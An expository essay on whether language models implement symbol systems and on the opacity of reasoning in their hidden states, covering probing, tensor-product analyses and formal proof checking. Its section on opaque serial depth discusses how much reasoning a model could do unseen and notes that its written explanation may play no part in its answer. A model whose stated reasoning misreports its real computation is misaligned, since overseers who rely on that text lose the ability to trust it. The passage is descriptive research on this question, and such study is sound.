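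The biggest limitation is that McCoy and colleagues generated their sentences from templates and chose tasks for which every input has a clear structure and a simple program could produce the right answer. Ordinary text contains idioms, vague words and sentences with more than one possible analysis. The researchers leave to future work the question of how well tensor products describe hidden states for such text.

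### Implemented, approximated or unnecessary

Supporters of Fodor and Pylyshyn could see these results as a vindication. Networks became good at language, logic and code, and researchers found fillers bound to roles inside one such network, GPT-OSS. On this reading, GPT-OSS implements a symbol system, and its units are only the hardware that system runs on.

McCoy and colleagues think that networks only approximate symbol systems. They adopt what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that a network gets closer to a symbol system as some quantity approaches a limit. They don't commit to which quantity, but mention the amount of training, network size and noise level as possibilities. Part of their evidence is that replacing one symbol with another should always have the expected effect in a true symbol system, and 90.3% is well below 100%.

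That shortfall could also arise because the fitted vectors are slightly wrong or the researchers chose the wrong roles. The full-stop experiment with varied sentences provides better evidence. The decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96% from the fitted ones, although it had been trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that DISCOVER produces a clean one. This is plausible, because fitting one vector per word and role to thousands of sentences averages out whatever is peculiar to each sentence. But some of what the averaging removes may be information that GPT-OSS uses and the decoder does not, rather than noise.

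People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from few examples. Cognitive scientists used to treat these abilities as evidence that the mind uses symbols. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that they are no longer good evidence, because modern neural networks have similar abilities. In one study, for example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

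Griffiths and colleagues don't conclude that symbols are irrelevant. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process by which it solves it. For example, one can explain how birds fly by describing the aerodynamics or the feathers and muscles. Similarly, grammar and logic may describe the problems people have to solve, while something more like a neural network describes how they solve them. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that the networks learned from text, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems had helped to produce.

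Griffiths and colleagues' argument depends on what is inside the networks. If a network can combine ideas without any internal symbols, perhaps people can too. But if it does so by binding fillers to roles, its success doesn't show that symbols are unnecessary. They anticipated this, and wrote that a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems could provide new support for the symbolic view. The experiments on GPT-OSS, reported in a paper that shares an author (McCoy) with theirs, are a step in that direction. But the human brain may work differently, and nobody has yet applied DISCOVER to recordings of brain activity.

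### Discrete grammar and continuous meaning

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models combine symbolic and continuous representations. Grammar is mostly discrete, while word meaning is mostly a matter of degree. For example, a subject is singular or plural and the verb agrees with it, but no clear rule determines when to use "fast" rather than "swift". A network can handle both because its units are nonlinear. Some respond gradually to inputs near zero and almost like an on/off switch to large ones.

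Boleda calls a model's behaviour near-discrete when a small part of the network encodes or processes one piece of linguistic information in a way that people can interpret and that affects the output. In an older translation network, changing a single neuron changed the French translation of "supported" from the past tense to the present. In BERT, one attention head links possessives to their nouns. In "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", it links "its" to "plant" despite the words between them.

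Several attention heads in GPT-2 small work together to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary". Boleda treats this as an interpretable algorithm that works on vectors.

The boundaries are blurred. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. Another study estimated that about 90% of GPT-2 small's attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Boleda emphasises the other 10%, because nothing forced them to specialise, and admits that the definition of "near-discrete" is fuzzy.

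Boleda's examples complement McCoy and colleagues' DISCOVER experiments but support a different claim. The examples mostly show that specific parts of models handle some grammatical jobs, while the experiments show that hidden states can have a compositional layout. A single neuron for tense is a local representation, but that doesn't make it part of a symbol structure. A tensor product can bind each word to its position even when it is spread over every unit in a layer.

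Boleda also points out that grammar is less discrete than it looks. In "A group of students is crossing the street", many speakers would also accept "are", because a group consists of several people. A symbol system with only "singular" and "plural" has to choose one for "group", but a tensor product can represent a mixture. Smolensky and others have extended the method to structures in which a role has several weighted fillers, such as 60% singular and 40% plural. McCoy and colleagues have so far tested only roles with a single filler.

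## The opacity of reasoning carried out in vectors

McCoy and colleagues' experiments showed how GPT-OSS's hidden states are organised on logic problems, but not how the model gets from two premises to a conclusion. When a symbolic program solves the same problems, anyone can inspect the steps it takes.

### One conclusion by two routes

The premises "All polite agents are cautious" and "No gamblers are cautious" imply "No gamblers are polite agents". A symbolic prover, a program that applies rules of logic to formulas, could derive this conclusion as follows, where $A$ stands for "is a polite agent", $G$ for "is a gambler" and $C$ for "is cautious".

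| Line | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\forall x\,(A(x) \to C(x))$ | Premise |
| 2 | $\forall x\,(G(x) \to \neg C(x))$ | Premise |
| 3 | $A(d) \to C(d)$ | Apply line 1 to any individual $d$ |
| 4 | $G(d) \to \neg C(d)$ | Apply line 2 to the same individual |
| 5 | $\neg C(d) \to \neg A(d)$ | Contraposition of line 3 |
| 6 | $G(d) \to \neg A(d)$ | Chain lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\forall x\,(G(x) \to \neg A(x))$ | Generalise line 6, since $d$ could be anyone |

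Every line of a symbolic derivation has a definite meaning and a named rule that justifies it. Someone who doubts the conclusion can look for the line where the argument goes wrong.

If the same premises take up 20 tokens, a decoder with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers computes 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, before it writes its first word. None of these states is a formula, and no layer is labeled "contraposition". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, but people generally can't interpret that mathematics in terms of the network's subject matter.

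### Two kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot know or follow the steps or contents that led to its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in 2004 to describe computer simulations, in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*).

Humphreys gave a more exact definition in 2009, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies to AI. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. Humphreys did not spell out what makes an element relevant, but presumably it has to bear on whether she should accept the result. The proof above is opaque to a person until she learns to read logical notation. Opacity is essential if a person could never know all the relevant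 elements, given her limits of time, money and computing power. A simulation with a trillion simple steps is opaque in this sense to every human.

Neural networks add a second problem, which Humphreys called representational opacity. In 2017, Ramón Alvarado and Humphreys wrote that opaque representations "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and asked whether some of them might be permanently unknowable. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how Humphreys had developed the idea by 2021. A network's representations are implicit, so people need a further inference or transformation to find out what they refer to, and often nobody knows which one. They are also distributed, whereas scientists are used to models in which each variable stands for one thing.

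A person who spent centuries studying the 2.6 million numbers could follow every multiplication and still not know what any of the vectors stood for. Distribution alone does not cause this representational opacity. The feature code for bats, climbers and caves was also distributed, but anyone could read it because each unit had a label.

For any piece of reasoning, one can ask about its contents, its rules and the account that the system gives of it.

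| Question | Symbolic prover | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What does an intermediate state stand for? | The formula on that line | Unknown until someone decodes it, and perhaps only partly known then |
| Which operation led to the next state? | A named rule of inference | Known arithmetic, usually with no known rule of inference |
| Does the written reasoning report either? | Yes, though a printed proof may leave out failed attempts | Possibly, but the text could omit or misdescribe what happened |

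### What probing can find in an inference

Probing can help show what a model's vectors contain, even when the model's answers are useless. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights to verify 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time. Linear probes on its hidden states identified the correct verdict with a score of 0.96, and also worked on logical structures they had not been trained on. The score was still 0.90 when the invalid conclusions contained exactly the same words as the valid ones, so the probes did not rely on vocabulary alone.

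Villuri and colleagues trace most of the failure to a single number. An example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), adapted here to yes/no answers, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's score for "yes" is always 0, while its score for "no" is −2 if the conclusion is valid and −1 if it is invalid. "Yes" always wins, although the score for "no" fully determines the right answer. Here the model fails only because its threshold is in the wrong place, and adding 1.5 to the score for "no" would make every answer correct.

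A high score doesn't guarantee that the probe reads validity and nothing else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument that also applies to logic. Let $T$ be 1 for valid conclusions and 0 for invalid ones, and let $N$ be 1 for plausible conclusions and 0 for implausible ones. A probe that computes

$$s = T + 0.5N$$

gives valid conclusions 1 or 1.5 and invalid ones 0 or 0.5. It separates them perfectly, just as a probe that computes $T$ alone would, but its score also changes with plausibility. In one of Klein's experiments, probes measured whether restaurant reviews praised the service, after training on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service usually matched. Rewriting only the comments on the food moved the scores of equally accurate probes by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

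Plausibility can confound probes for logical validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that models represent the two properties along similar directions. Adding a plausibility vector biased the models' judgements of validity, and adding a validity vector biased their judgements of plausibility. A model might therefore be more likely to classify an argument as valid if it concludes "No gamblers are polite agents" than if it is also valid but has an absurd-sounding conclusion.

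Vompa and Tammet (2026) studied inferences that take several steps in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on artificial problems made up of facts, if–then rules and a statement to prove. For example, a problem might give statements 0 and 2 as facts, with one rule that derives 4 from them and another that derives 3 from 4, so proving 3 takes two steps. A symbolic program can solve such problems by forward chaining, applying the rules to everything known so far until nothing new follows. The input also labelled each item's logical function, such as "rule" or "conclusion". Each layer rotates the hidden states, which makes these labels harder to find, but Vompa and Tammet could still detect them throughout the network after reversing the rotation. Detecting the labels does not show that the networks derived one statement after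 another, as the symbolic program does.

With enough layers, these transformers did almost as well when they answered immediately as when they wrote out the steps, even on problems with more statements than those in training. They still needed the written steps for proofs longer than those in training. The input also helped them somewhat by labeling rules and conclusions, which a model that reads English has to identify without labels.

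Even if probes could decode every intermediate statement, they would not show which inference rules the network used. Suppose the validity of the gambler syllogism becomes decodable at layer 12. One network might have used contraposition. Another might have compared groups, with all polite agents inside the group of cautious people and all gamblers outside it. A third might have recognised the pattern "All …, no …, so no …" from its training data. Probe accuracy could be the same at every layer for all three. The third network would probably fail if someone reworded the second premise as "Gamblers are never cautious", so varying the problems would reveal more than another probe.

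*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) came closer to identifying rules by trying to recover a reasoning tree from attention weights. Such a tree would show which statements fed into which, but not which rule was applied at each branch.

Researchers have traced how Gemma 2B makes a verb agree with its subject in number. For simple tasks like this, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) is too pessimistic in calling it impossible to identify the high-level logical rules by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs. That pessimism has more support for longer reasoning. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed reasoning that "we cannot yet trace" among the risks of larger models.

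Probes are also limited to categories that researchers choose in advance. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that reason in a series of vectors, called continuous thoughts, before they answer. It used probes to detect the current state of a calculation, the next state, the final answer and each input. These probes would not have detected anything else the thoughts might have contained.

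Richer categories reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) try to decode whole statements, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from "Greg is a nurse". Someone still has to think of the relation "WorksAs" first, and a vector may represent something that no language has a word for. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider it too fragile to map internal states onto ready-made categories such as belief and desire. They want researchers to start with careful tests of behaviour in many situations and to use internal methods alongside them.

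### Opaque serial depth

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) proposes a way to set an upper limit on how much reasoning a model could do without writing anything down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations, each dependent on the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next.

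The calculation breaks the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because both pairs can be added at once and then their sums added together. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output.

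| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the products | Apply the activation function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. It could be lower, because the definition uses the shallowest set of operations that computes the same function, and a shallower set than this one may exist. Finding the shallowest set is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. They also limit the number of operations, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input would make any computation look shallow.

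For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound depends on the number of tokens $T$ in the text.

| Model | Upper bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Longer texts hardly raise the bound. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps for the largest model, because attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel.

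Information in a transformer can pass to higher layers and later tokens, but it can return from a high layer to a low one only if the model generates a token and takes it back as input. Written steps therefore keep the bound on opaque computation low, because an opaque chain ends at each token people can understand and a new one begins. If Gemma 3 27B writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole computation could involve a chain of up to about 11.7 million steps, but no unreadable stretch could exceed 11,662. If the model instead fed its final hidden state back in at each step, as models with continuous thoughts do, all 11.7 million steps could be opaque. If a model keeps unreadable vectors in a permanent memory and continues to compute with them, neither its size nor the length of the text limits the opaque chain.

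These figures are upper limits on the length of a hidden chain of reasoning, and the actual chain may be far shorter. Still, a seven-line proof should fit easily into 11,662 steps, so a model could solve the gambler syllogism before it writes a word. Any explanation it then gave might have played no part in reaching the answer. The argument that a model has to reason in its written output applies only to problems that need very long chains.

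The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and considering how the model learned to write that text. Training on human writing makes a model more likely to use words as people do, but heavy training for correct answers could weaken this tendency. A readable token also shows only part of the computation at one moment, and it may show what that part contains without showing the rule that produced it.

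### Do models use the steps they write?

A direct test is to remove the written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced it with filler text of the same length on problems that require combining a series of mathematical operations in order. Every open model tested dropped to the baseline. This happened even with types of operation for which a transformer could, in theory, find the answer without written steps. The paper had predicted that performance would barely fall in those cases. On a retrieval task, filler lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only 2 percentage points on problems of length 4, but by 80 points on problems of length 16.

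Written steps also help with syllogisms. In the study of validity and plausibility, ten models judged arguments with and without a chain of thought. When they wrote out their reasoning, all ten scored above 89%, and plausibility influenced their answers less. The paper's measure of this bias, which is zero when plausibility has no effect, ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without written steps and from −0.006 to 0.147 with them.

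These results show that the text affects the answer, but the model could also depend on something it doesn't write down. One way to check is to probe the hidden states for the final answer while the model is still writing. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reviews two earlier attempts. One decoded the final answer early when the questions were easy, and the other could decode precise answers only one or two steps before the end. The paper warns that a probe for the final answer may be detecting the candidate that the model is about to write, which is often the same, so it uses a second probe to predict that candidate from the same position. Even if the final answer can be decoded early, the model may not be using it yet.

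### Understanding without looking inside

Opacity matters less for some purposes than for others. In 2022, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that people can gain understanding from a model without knowing how it works inside. They can learn about segregated neighbourhoods from a computer simulation, for instance, without knowing how it was coded. In her view, understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

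Ratti argues that biologists can't turn a large network into an explanation of how a cancer develops, because they can't match its parts to biological mechanisms. But they can use it to sort tumours into types, and check the types against clinical and laboratory measurements. Similarly, Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque methods for imaging black holes only if other methods provide an independent check. Computational reliabilism, named in the subtitle of *Grounds for trust* (2019), is the view that researchers may believe a program's results if the program is usually right.

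These replies all concern people who use a network to study something else. Researchers who ask how a language model gets from "no gamblers are cautious" to its conclusion need to understand the model's internal process. They can't tell from its correct answers alone whether it used contraposition, compared groups or matched a familiar pattern.

Symbolic programs can be opaque too. Humphreys's original examples were simulations, which follow explicit instructions. In a more recent case, from November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the AI model Claude. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and comes with millions of lines of code in Lean, a language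 for computer-checkable proofs. Reading the proof at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 520 days.

The Riemann proof is therefore epistemically opaque to almost everyone, though it consists entirely of symbols. It isn't representationally opaque, because a trained reader can pick any line and find out what it means and what justifies it. A computer can also check every line.

### Checking a product instead of its making

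A proof can be checked line by line even if nobody knows how its author found it. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, credited to an internal Claude model. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of rule for transforming the points of a space) on a Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller closed subspace within itself, apart from the trivial cases. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Antipov (2026) reported on 3 December, in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, that a computer check of the proof had succeeded.

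In a separate check, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean version from scratch, and three independent checking programs accepted it. The proof had no gaps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The audit also unpacked every definition in the formal statement to make sure that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have been correct but not new. The checking programs could not have detected this mix-up, because they verify only that a conclusion follows and leave people to judge whether it answers the intended question.

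None of this required interpreting Claude's hidden states. The same approach works for the gambler syllogism. If a language model gives the seven-line proof along with its answer, a simple program can check the proof, regardless of what happened in the 640 hidden states.

The approach needs exact rules for what counts as correct, which most uses of language don't have. No proof checker can decide whether "bat" means the animal in a particular story, or whether a summary is fair. A checked proof guarantees only its own conclusion. It doesn't explain why the model got an earlier problem wrong or show that an answer given without a proof is right.
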